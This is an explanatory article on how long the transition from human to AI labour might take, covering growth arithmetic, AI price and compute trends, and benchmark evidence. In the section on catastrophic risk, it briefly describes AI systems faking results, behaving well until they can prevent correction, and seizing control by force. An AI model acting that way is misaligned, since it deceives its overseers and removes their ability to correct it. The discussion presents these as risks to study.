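# Years or decades: how long the shift from human-dominated to AI-dominated work would take

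## What is being timed, and between which two points

The transition from human to AI labour is the shift from an economy in which people do most of the work to one in which artificial intelligence (AI) does most of it. Its duration is the time between a stated start point and a stated end point, regardless of when it starts. People often assume that so large a change needs decades, while simple quantitative models tend to give years. The gap comes partly from real disagreement about how AI and economies behave, and partly from people timing different things.

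The date at which the transition begins is separate from how long it lasts, and a forecaster could be decades wrong about the first but right about the second. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, estimated both in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. He put the chance that AI would make most human work much faster at about 25% within 20 years and about 50% within 40. But once AI had doubled human productivity, he expected human labour to be obsolete in only about three more years, with a range of one to five.

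The opposite combination is just as consistent. Someone might think the transition began with AI that writes software and still expect it to take fifty years, because courts, hospitals and building sites change slowly.

### Tasks, and who does them

Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks, such as drafting a contract, loading a lorry or calming an angry customer. A task is automated when a machine takes it over from people. A job can still exist after machines take over many of its tasks, so "AI does 30% of tasks" is a different claim from "30% of people have lost their jobs".

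It also matters whether AI and people are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as one taxi driver can replace another. They are complements if having more of one makes the other worth more, as with drivers and taxis. A "share of the work" is hard to define for complements. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, gave a farming example in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026. Without machines, yields in modern agriculture would probably fall by well over 90%, and without people they would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than the whole harvest, so nobody can divide it into a part due to machines and a part due to people. Counting tasks avoids this problem, because one can ask who does each task.

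Counting tasks requires a way to weight them. Tom Davidson, who wrote a long study of the transition for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023, weights each task by the total pay for the hours people spent on it in 2020. A task that earned workers $2 trillion counts twice as much as one that earned them $1 trillion. The fixed base year keeps the weights constant, but they become outdated as new tasks appear and workers move into work that machines cannot yet do.

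A cognitive task, in the narrow sense, is one that a person can do entirely with a computer. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a wider sense that includes anything the brain does, so a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak counts as cognitive, though turning the wrench does not. The narrow sense suits questions of timing better, because an AI that can make the plumber's decision still can't fix the leak until something can also turn the wrench.

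### The start and end points in use

Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that the AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing it.

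Davidson concedes that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A start at 5% could reflect one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

Christiano's start and end points, doubled human productivity and obsolete human labour, describe AI's effect on the economy. So does another of Davidson's measures, the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in about 24 years. It would double in 14 years at 5%, and in a little under four at 20%. Davidson chose 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up with events at that pace.

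The labour share is a measure that statistical offices already publish. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines it as the percentage of output that goes to workers. In the simple model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a sector's labour share falls by one percentage point for each additional percentage point of its tasks that machines take over, and would be zero if machines did everything.

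The labour share is a poor marker of the start, though. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the US share stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9%. AI cannot have caused most of that fall. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the decades-long decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, holds that even the recent surge in productivity predates AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). A drop of ten points over a quarter of a century could be ordinary drift, so the labour share becomes informative only once the transition is well under way and the fall is too fast for drift to explain, such as thirty points in a decade.

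Cotra instead proposes milestones based on what would happen to a sector if all the people in it vanished. At "adequacy", the AI could just barely keep producing on its own. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer. A related end point is "self-sufficient AI", which could maintain and enlarge its own population without any humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never come.

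Any end point at 100% carries that danger. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason why even single tasks might never be fully automated. The cost of making an AI system more accurate climbs steeply as the system approaches full reliability, so for many tasks the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run, is to automate part of the task and leave the rest to a person. If that is right, a measure that ends only at 100% could run for a very long time after most of the change was over.

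### The 10-to-90 span

The 10-to-90 span is the time AI's share of some quantity takes to rise from 10% to 90%. It leaves out the early years, when a single lucky application can move the figure, and the last tenth, where people may keep paying for a human judge or nanny. The span is undefined if AI's share levels off below 90%, say at 70%.

As AI's share of work rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio of AI work to human work grows 81-fold, from one unit for every nine to nine for every one. That is a little over six doublings, or just under two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

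Any estimate of how long the shift will take has to state what it measures, and the most important choice is between what AI can do and what people use it for. Davidson calls the first "capabilities takeoff" and the second "impact takeoff", and points out that either could be faster than the other. AI might learn to do nearly everything within two years, while regulation and safety worries hold back its use for decades. Or use might catch up quickly, if more capable systems take less work to integrate than their predecessors did. In his extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until AI systems seize control by force.

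An imagined economy shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that half of all wages pay for cognitive tasks and half for physical ones, and that workers initially receive 60% of income. In year 0, AI could readily automate 10% of cognitive tasks, and this share rises ten points a year to reach 100% in year 9. Firms adopt AI more slowly. Their use of it for cognitive tasks starts from zero in year 1 and rises five points a year to reach 100% in year 21. AI-controlled robots take over physical tasks at the same pace ten years later, from year 11 to year 31.

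Another assumption is that each task keeps its share of total spending, so the labour share falls in proportion to the tasks workers lose. The last is that output per person doubles when AI does half of all tasks, because workers then have twice as much time for the other half and AI doubles the output of the tasks it takes over.

| What is timed | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, 20% to 100% (Davidson's pair) | year 1 | year 9 | 8 years |
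| Cognitive tasks AI does in practice, 10% to 90% | year 3 | year 19 | 16 years |
| All tasks AI does in practice, 10% to 90% | year 5 | year 27 | 22 years |
| Doubled productivity to obsolete labour (Christiano's pair) | year 16 | year 31 | 15 years |
| Labour share, from 45% to 15% | year 11 | year 21 | 10 years |

Every row describes the same economy, so two forecasters could agree about every event and still give different lengths, one eight years and the other 22. Davidson's period ends seven years before Christiano's begins. Cotra finds that forecasts of dates also depend on definitions. When someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

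### "Slow" and "fast" takeoff

Researchers first argued about duration using the term "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability or impact. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt change.

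In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* makes clear that he was timing the period from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which begins roughly where Davidson's period ends.

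In 2018, Christiano redefined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This tests whether growth accelerates smoothly, with a period of rapid growth before the period of extreme growth. Past growth has nearly always been smooth in this sense. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the only apparent exceptions fall between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, around and after the beginning of agriculture, when records are thin.

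A process can pass the test and still be over very quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI and people are perfect substitutes, so their outputs add up, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%. With a little growth in human output, that was enough to double the total, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet if human output stays constant, the 10-to-90 span for AI's share of output is exactly four years, the time AI output takes to grow 81-fold.

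In a 2018 interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that by "slow" he still meant something very fast by most people's standards, perhaps two years between AI with very significant economic impact and AI that does literally everything. That would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that newcomers predictably hear "slow" as "a long way off". Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and suspected that a smooth takeoff would tend to arrive sooner because useful early AI would speed up the work on later AI.

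### Why duration matters for catastrophic risk

Much of the interest in these definitions came from people worried that AI systems might pursue aims their makers never intended, with irreversible results. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a slower takeoff gives society time to learn, because it makes new choices every day instead of a single choice that could destroy the world, and most mistakes do limited harm and teach a lesson. Davidson adds that a longer transition leaves more time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and more time for the technology to spread before any one group gains an overwhelming lead. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), reproduced in the forum copy *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff.

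A longer transition also creates problems. Christiano said in 2018 that a developer in a slow transition cannot confine its AI to a few well-understood jobs, because the AI has to compete in a world already full of other capable AI. Agreements between companies and governments also have to hold for years and include many more parties.

What he told Filan three years later raises a subtler problem. When a developer catches an AI system faking its results, the natural remedy is to judge the system over a longer period, so that faking no longer succeeds. That works for every failure anyone has seen, but it does nothing about a system that behaves well until it can prevent people from correcting it at all. Extra years therefore help only to the extent that early failures resemble later ones.

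For this purpose, the duration that matters is mainly how long AI takes to become able to do the work. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. In the imagined economy above, a government that waited for the labour share to fall to 45% would act no earlier than year 11, two years after AI became able to readily automate every cognitive task.

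## Why simple growth models give years

Christiano's estimate of one to five years comes from comparing two growth rates. He told Filan that the cost of running an AI system halves in roughly a year, not a decade. This has mattered little so far, because cheaper self-driving software does not put many more cars on the road. But once AI systems can do the work of researchers and labourers, running twice as many is like having twice as many workers.

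Christiano illustrated how abrupt the shift could be with a model in which people and AI are completely interchangeable, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output grows by a couple of percent a year and AI output by perhaps 100%. While AI contributes little, the total grows at about the human rate. Growth speeds up as AI output catches up with human output, and a few years later AI produces nearly all of the total. Christiano called this "a very unrealistic model" and himself more a hobbyist than an expert on such questions, but he thought more realistic assumptions would produce the same basic pattern.

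### The arithmetic

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, 99 from people and one from AI. Each year, human output grows 3% and AI output doubles.

| Year | Human output | AI output | AI's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 108 | 8 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 115 | 32 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 122 | 128 | 51% | 53% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,024 | 89% | 89% |

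Nobody has to lose a job in this economy. Human output is a third higher after ten years, and its share falls so far only because AI output has grown a thousandfold. Total output is nearly twelve times as large, which is hard to believe for a single decade. The growth rate of total output is the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it rises as AI's share rises. Davidson's measure, the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, is about three and a half years here.

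The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let g be the growth rate of human output and h that of AI output, both as continuous rates. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 3% a year is ln 1.03, or about 0.03, and doubling every year is ln 2, or about 0.69. After t years, human output is its starting value times e^(gt), and AI output is its starting value times e^(ht). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio R of AI output to human output:

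R(t) = R(0) × e^((h − g)t)

AI's share of the total is R/(1 + R). If m is the moment at which the two outputs are equal, the share is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − g)(t − m)))

This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. It is nearly flat at first, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again as it approaches 100%. R grows 81-fold as AI's share rises from 10% to 90%. Setting e^((h − g)T) equal to 81 and solving for T gives the 10-to-90 span:

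T = ln 81 / (h − g) ≈ 4.4 / (h − g)

With human output growing 3% a year, the spans are as follows.

| Yearly growth of AI output | 10-to-90 span |
|---|---|
| 19% | 30 years |
| 28% | 20 years |
| 60% | 10 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 6.6 years |
| 13-fold | 1.7 years |
| nearly 6,800-fold | 6 months |

A transition of decades therefore requires AI output to grow at a rate that would be good for an established company but very poor for AI. A transition of months requires growth far faster than any on record. A wide range of growth rates between these two produces a transition of years, which is why simple models so often give that result.

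The starting level of AI output does not appear in the formula. If AI needed ten times as much computing power per job as people had thought, its output at any moment would be a tenth as large. With yearly doubling, every milestone would then arrive about three and a half years later, but the span would still be 6.6 years. Many objections to short transitions are likewise reasons to expect a later start rather than a longer transition.

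Growth in human output hardly matters either, so the span depends almost entirely on h. If human output didn't grow, the span would be 6.3 years instead of 6.6. If people gave up work so quickly that human output shrank by 10% a year, it would be 5.5.

The model also comes close to Christiano's own figures. If AI doubles total output by producing as much as humans do, its share is then 50%. Growing from 50% to 90% takes half the span, or 3.3 years, compared with his central guess of about three. His range of one to five years corresponds to a final AI share of 66% to 97%.

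### What could stand in for h

The right value for h would be the growth rate of AI labour output, meaning the amount of work AI does, measured in the same units as human work. No standard statistic measures this. Researchers have measured AI prices, the hardware AI runs on and spending on AI, and each changes at a rate that one could put into the formula.

The fastest estimate is for the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could get 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later,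 another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents each.

The 13-fold figure is an average over quite different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They also fell 75-fold a year for scores that AI had only just reached, but 4.7-fold a year for the same scores two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one by Cottier and colleagues that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another by Erol and colleagues of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

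In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that prices may be falling partly because investors cover the developers' losses. For at least one large developer, those losses are too small to explain much of a 13-fold fall in prices. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion in the September quarter of 2026. Prices about 3% higher would have closed that gap if sales had held up.

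Economists who study market prices find a slower decline. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. After adjusting for quality, they found that prices fell by about 70% a year, so a dollar bought 3.3 times as much after a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar index from more than 21,000 posted prices and found that it fell by about half each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes Zhu's yearly rate by two thirds, so the exact figure is unreliable.

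Zhu also applied the method that statistical agencies use for software, which tracks the price of the same product over time. By that measure, prices fell only about 10% a year, which would give a span of over sixty years. But this method misses most of the fall in the price of quality, which happens as better models arrive and buyers switch to them. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely cut the price of an existing model.

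AI hardware has grown about as fast as the quality-adjusted price has fallen. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). More recent growth looks slower. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's equivalent figure for 2023 was roughly 6-fold. Raw computing power may understate what the newer chips can do, because running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when these are included.

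Revenue has grown about as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic's own growth partly reflects its overtaking a larger rival. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone grew about 12-fold in the year to September 2026, according to the accounts Ehsan describes, but the company warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

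| Measure | Yearly growth | Span if h were equal to it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score per dollar (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 1.7 years |
| AI quality per dollar, on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.3-fold | 3.8 years |
| AI quality per dollar, from posted prices (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 6.3 years |
| Total computing power since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 3.3-fold | 3.8 years |
| Computing power sold per quarter since 2024 (Josh You) | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
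| Capacity for running agents (Li) | 4.6-fold | 2.9 years |
| Anthropic and OpenAI revenue in 2024 (You and Bye) | 3-fold | 4.1 years |

AI revenue is about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output. You and Bye calculate that if it tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they call this calculation very naive and not a reasonable forecast. In the two-rate model, AI's share would take 4.4 years to climb from 0.1% to 10% and another 4.1 years to reach 90%. So for the first half of that period, AI would still look like a small industry growing extraordinarily fast.

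You and Bye also describe the more usual path for a maturing industry, in which growth slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and finally to the 20–30% of today's technology giants. If AI output grew at 20–30% a year throughout, the shift would take 19 to 29 years.

### Why none of these is AI labour output

A fall in price raises output only if buyers spend some of what they save. If the price falls 13-fold, buyers who keep the same budget get 13 times as much, those who triple their budget get 39 times as much, and those who spend none of the savings get no more than before. The price of reaching a fixed score also reflects only what AI can already do. Suppose a person charges $50 to check a contract and an AI does it equally well for $1. If the AI's price drops to 8 cents, the customer saves another 92 cents, but contracts that only a person can check cost the same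 as before.

Doing well on a test is also different from doing a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability.

Zhu's strongest evidence against using 13-fold as h is that the price of a completed task stopped falling over the period that could be measured. Newer models "reason" at length before they answer, so they use more tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge. Token use rose faster than the price per token fell. If the price per completed task is the right measure, AI output grows only because spending grows, and the span is closer to four years than two.

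The same problem rules out counting tokens. Weekly volume on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. Much of that growth may come from longer reasoning on each job. Counting agents is no better. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents that could soon exist, but it assumes that they run on cheap models, which may not be able to do a typical worker's job.

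Computing power is an input to AI work. Some of it goes to training new models instead of doing work for customers, and the amount of work each chip does changes as software improves. Multiplying hardware growth by the 13-fold fall in price, which gives growth of more than 40-fold a year, would count some progress twice because better chips are one reason prices fall.

Revenue comes closest to an economic measure of output, but it depends on price as well as quantity. If revenue triples while the price of a given quality falls by 70%, buyers are getting ten times as much AI. AI's contribution has grown closer to tenfold if the extra AI does work that firms would otherwise have paid people to do, and closer to threefold if it drafts emails that nobody would have paid a person to write. The low price is evidence against the model, because if AI could do whatever a worker does at a small fraction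 of the wage, firms would already have stopped hiring people at that wage.

Despite these doubts about h, every growth rate in the table, from about twofold to 13-fold a year, gives a span of between one and seven years. For the span to exceed ten years, AI output would have to grow by less than 60% a year, well below all of these rates. Anyone arguing for decades therefore has to show either that growth will slow a great deal or that the model leaves out something important.

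### The assumptions behind the short answer

The model treats people and AI as interchangeable, so an extra unit of AI work is always worth as much as an extra unit of human work. Dropping this assumption generally makes the transition longer. If some human work complements AI work, people keep a larger share of the total as AI becomes abundant, and AI's share might never reach 90%.

In this model, AI can also do every task from the start, and it does more of each one every year. In reality, it becomes able to do some tasks long before others. That lengthens the transition if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, because AI has to improve for many years to get from the easy ones to the hard ones. It could shorten the transition if most tasks are about equally hard, because by the time AI can do them, there might be enough cheap computing power for it to take over nearly all of them at once.

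The model assumes that the growth rate h stays constant. Christiano himself pointed out that AI progress depends on investment in research, and his best guess in 2021 was that it would slow down. A slowdown would lengthen the transition, while a speed-up would shorten it, for instance if AI did more of the research.

Another assumption is that people use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. Delays in adoption push the whole transition later, but they lengthen it only if they are uneven. If every firm took five years to adopt each new ability, the S-curve would move five years to the right and keep its shape, but it would stretch if some firms took one year and others took twenty. Delay could also shorten the transition if unused abilities accumulate during a legal ban and firms adopt them all when it ends.

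Finally, the model assumes that AI can produce output without physical equipment. This causes little error for work done entirely on a computer, although the AI itself needs chips, buildings and power stations, and shortages of those would hold down h. For other work, dropping the assumption makes the transition longer, because someone has to build the robots before AI can lay bricks or wash a patient.

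## How far it is from partly able to fully able AI

The length of the transition also depends on how much AI has to improve between being able to do some cognitive work and being able to do all of it. AI systems could play chess decades before they could draft a usable contract, and they still do plenty of work badly. Dividing the size of this gap by the speed at which AI improves gives the number of years needed to close it.

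### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson's 2023 study measures the distance from partly able to fully able AI in effective compute. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust it to its data, and models have generally become more capable as that number has grown. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer calculations. Effective compute combines both factors, so an algorithm that halves the calculations needed doubles the effective compute of each chip. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms.

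Davidson's model starts with the compute needed to train AI that could do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His median guess is that this would take 10^36 FLOP, about a trillion times the 10^24 FLOP used to train the largest models of 2022.

He then works back to AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that it would take ten thousand times less effective compute, or 10^32 FLOP, which makes the gap four orders of magnitude. The model interpolates between the two points. If tasks were spread evenly across the gap, AI could readily automate another 20% of them with each additional order of magnitude.

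The remaining input is the yearly growth of effective compute, which comes from cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending. Davidson cites estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years and that algorithms doubled in efficiency every 10 to 16 months. Chips therefore added 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms added 0.23 to 0.36. He expected effective compute to grow by about one order of magnitude, or tenfold, a year for a while, so spending on the largest training runs would have to grow three- to fivefold a year to make up the difference. In the full model, AI also speeds up research, which raises the growth rate during the transition.

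If the growth rate is constant, the calculation is a single division, with both quantities in orders of magnitude:

duration = gap / yearly growth

A gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to cross at tenfold growth a year. Davidson thought growth beyond the 20% mark would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold. The table gives the number of years for several gaps and growth rates.

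| Gap | 36% growth a year (0.13 orders) | 5-fold (0.7 orders) | 10-fold (1 order) | 100-fold (2 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 7.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 orders | 30 | 5.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 orders | 68 | 13 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 30 orders | 225 | 43 | 30 | 15 |

For the transition to take 30 years with growth unchanged, the gap would have to be 30 orders of magnitude. Even if the models of 2022 had already been at the 20% mark, full automation would then take 10^54 FLOP. Cotra's earlier study, on which Davidson built, put the computation done by all nervous systems over the whole of evolution at about 10^41 FLOP. The transition would also take 30 years if the gap stayed the same and growth fell to about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, roughly what cheaper chips alone would give, with flat spending and no better algorithms. A less far-fetched route to 30 years combines a gap of nine orders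 of magnitude with twofold growth a year.

### Where the four orders come from

Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson's figure is a compromise between arguments that point in opposite directions.

The case for a small gap rests on comparisons between brains. Even if evolution had shaped chimpanzees to do human cognitive tasks, they could perhaps not do 20% of them, yet a human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Making an AI model three times as large, and increasing its training data in proportion, takes about ten times the compute, so by this comparison the whole gap could be a single order of magnitude. Christiano used the same comparison in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He thought a chimpanzee that was really trying to be a good employee would already be worth a lot, so the step up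 to a human would be less abrupt than people suppose. But he also thought that step might be smaller than the one between two successive versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, so he expected AI to make it quickly.

Davidson also argues that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and somebody who does 20% of them usually needs to know about the rest. Firms can reorganise work so that a machine takes over one part, but this tends to take decades. If they don't have that long, an AI that can usefully take over 20% of a job may need to be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

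One reason to expect a large gap is that AI and people are good at different things. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without bringing us close to automating the rest. AI has an advantage where there are many examples to learn from, feedback comes quickly, answers are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes do little harm. It could likewise automate a fifth of all tasks using these advantages, then remain unable to do tasks without them for a long time. Davidson looked at how language models improved with scale and found that the compute they seemed to need differed by about four orders of magnitude even among standard benchmarks, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

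His estimate ranged from one to nine orders of magnitude. The upper limit is nine because his model put twelve orders between the AI of 2022 and his end point, and he left at least three of those orders for reaching the 20% mark. He did so because the 2022 AI could do hardly any jobs.

The length of the transition depends more on whether all minds fit on one scale from stupid to clever than on any of the numbers. The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that they do, but people who argue from comparative advantage reject that assumption.

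### What has changed since 2023

Several of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. He assumed investors would be "waking up" to AI around 2034, after which spending would rise much faster. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI now exceeds the top of the range he gave for the whole industry. He also judged that AI at the time could not readily automate even 1% of tasks, which is no longer believable.

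Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP for full automation now looks too high as well, though this is harder to show. If effective compute has grown by an order of magnitude a year since 2022, the best models of 2026 are at about 10^28. If they are also near the 20% mark, a gap of four orders of magnitude would put full automation at 10^32, where Davidson put the 20% mark. He found that a lower requirement makes the transition considerably faster, partly because it leaves less room for a large gap.

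The estimate of the gap itself has not aged in the same way, because it was never a forecast of a date.

### How long AI took to pass people in single fields

In some fields, AI has already gone from beginner to better than the best people, which offers a rough test of how far it is from partly able to fully able AI. The research group AI Impacts measured this progress in several of these fields.

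| Field | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any human | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner to top professional | about 21 years |
| Labelling photographs | untrained person to trained person | about 3 years |

Taken at face value, most of these cases favour decades. But chess programmers had little money, and their progress depended heavily on computers getting faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they gained about seven orders of magnitude over those 49 years, not counting better programs. At one order of magnitude a year, the same gain would take seven years. The human range in chess was wide, but crossing it took half a century mainly because computing power grew so slowly.

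How long the progress takes also depends on the starting point. Go programs played at amateur level for decades. Then AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. Progress from beginner to champion took over thirty years, but only months of that were spent getting from the level of an ordinary professional to that of a champion. By then, a new method had arrived and a large company was paying for the computers.

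Research mathematics is a more important case because it is a profession. In *Solving math word problems* (2021), OpenAI reported that its best system scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, compared with 60% for a small group of children aged 9 to 12. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). AI took five years to go from the level of a schoolchild to proving a conjecture that the world's specialists had failed to prove, and only 15 months of that came after the Olympiad result.

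*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, reports that mathematicians and AI settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Mathematics had all the conditions that speed up the transition from partly able to fully able AI. Developers were spending heavily, general-purpose models brought in knowledge from other fields, and computers can check formal proofs, so a system can practise on millions of problems without a person checking its answers. Early chess programs had an equally clear measure of success, but they could not learn from it and had very little computing power. A clear measure of success is therefore not enough for a fast transition, though it may be necessary.

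Even fast crossings could add up to a slow transition. Programs passed the best people at chess in the late 1990s, at Go in 2016 and at proving theorems in 2026, a span of nearly thirty years and far longer than the crossing in mathematics took. If other kinds of work follow one at a time, the whole transition might take decades even if each crossing takes only a few years. If one general model improves at all of them together, the transition takes little longer than a single crossing. Measurements on many kinds of work can help to distinguish these two cases.

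### Broad measurements of real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The projects are among the hardest work that anyone has turned into a test, and the median one had taken the professional about 11 hours. Human judges decided whether the AI's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other strong models scored about 21%.

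EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI has published on its own research staff's work. In March 2026, AI agents working without human help completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The widest survey is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, wrote about 12,000 examples of them, and had 41 language models answer these. People with experience of each job rated the answers more than 60,000 times. Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. For the best models, the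 share of usable answers on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

These figures give 10-to-90 spans if we assume, as in the two-rate model, that the ratio of successes to failures grows at a constant rate. A full span requires that ratio to grow 81-fold, and on the Remote Labor Index it grew about 27-fold in a year.

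| Measure | Observed change | 10-to-90 span at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | 1.4 years |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% in 7 months | 2.0 years |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% in 7 months | 2.4 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, 1.5-hour tasks | 60% to 70% in 15 months | 12 years |

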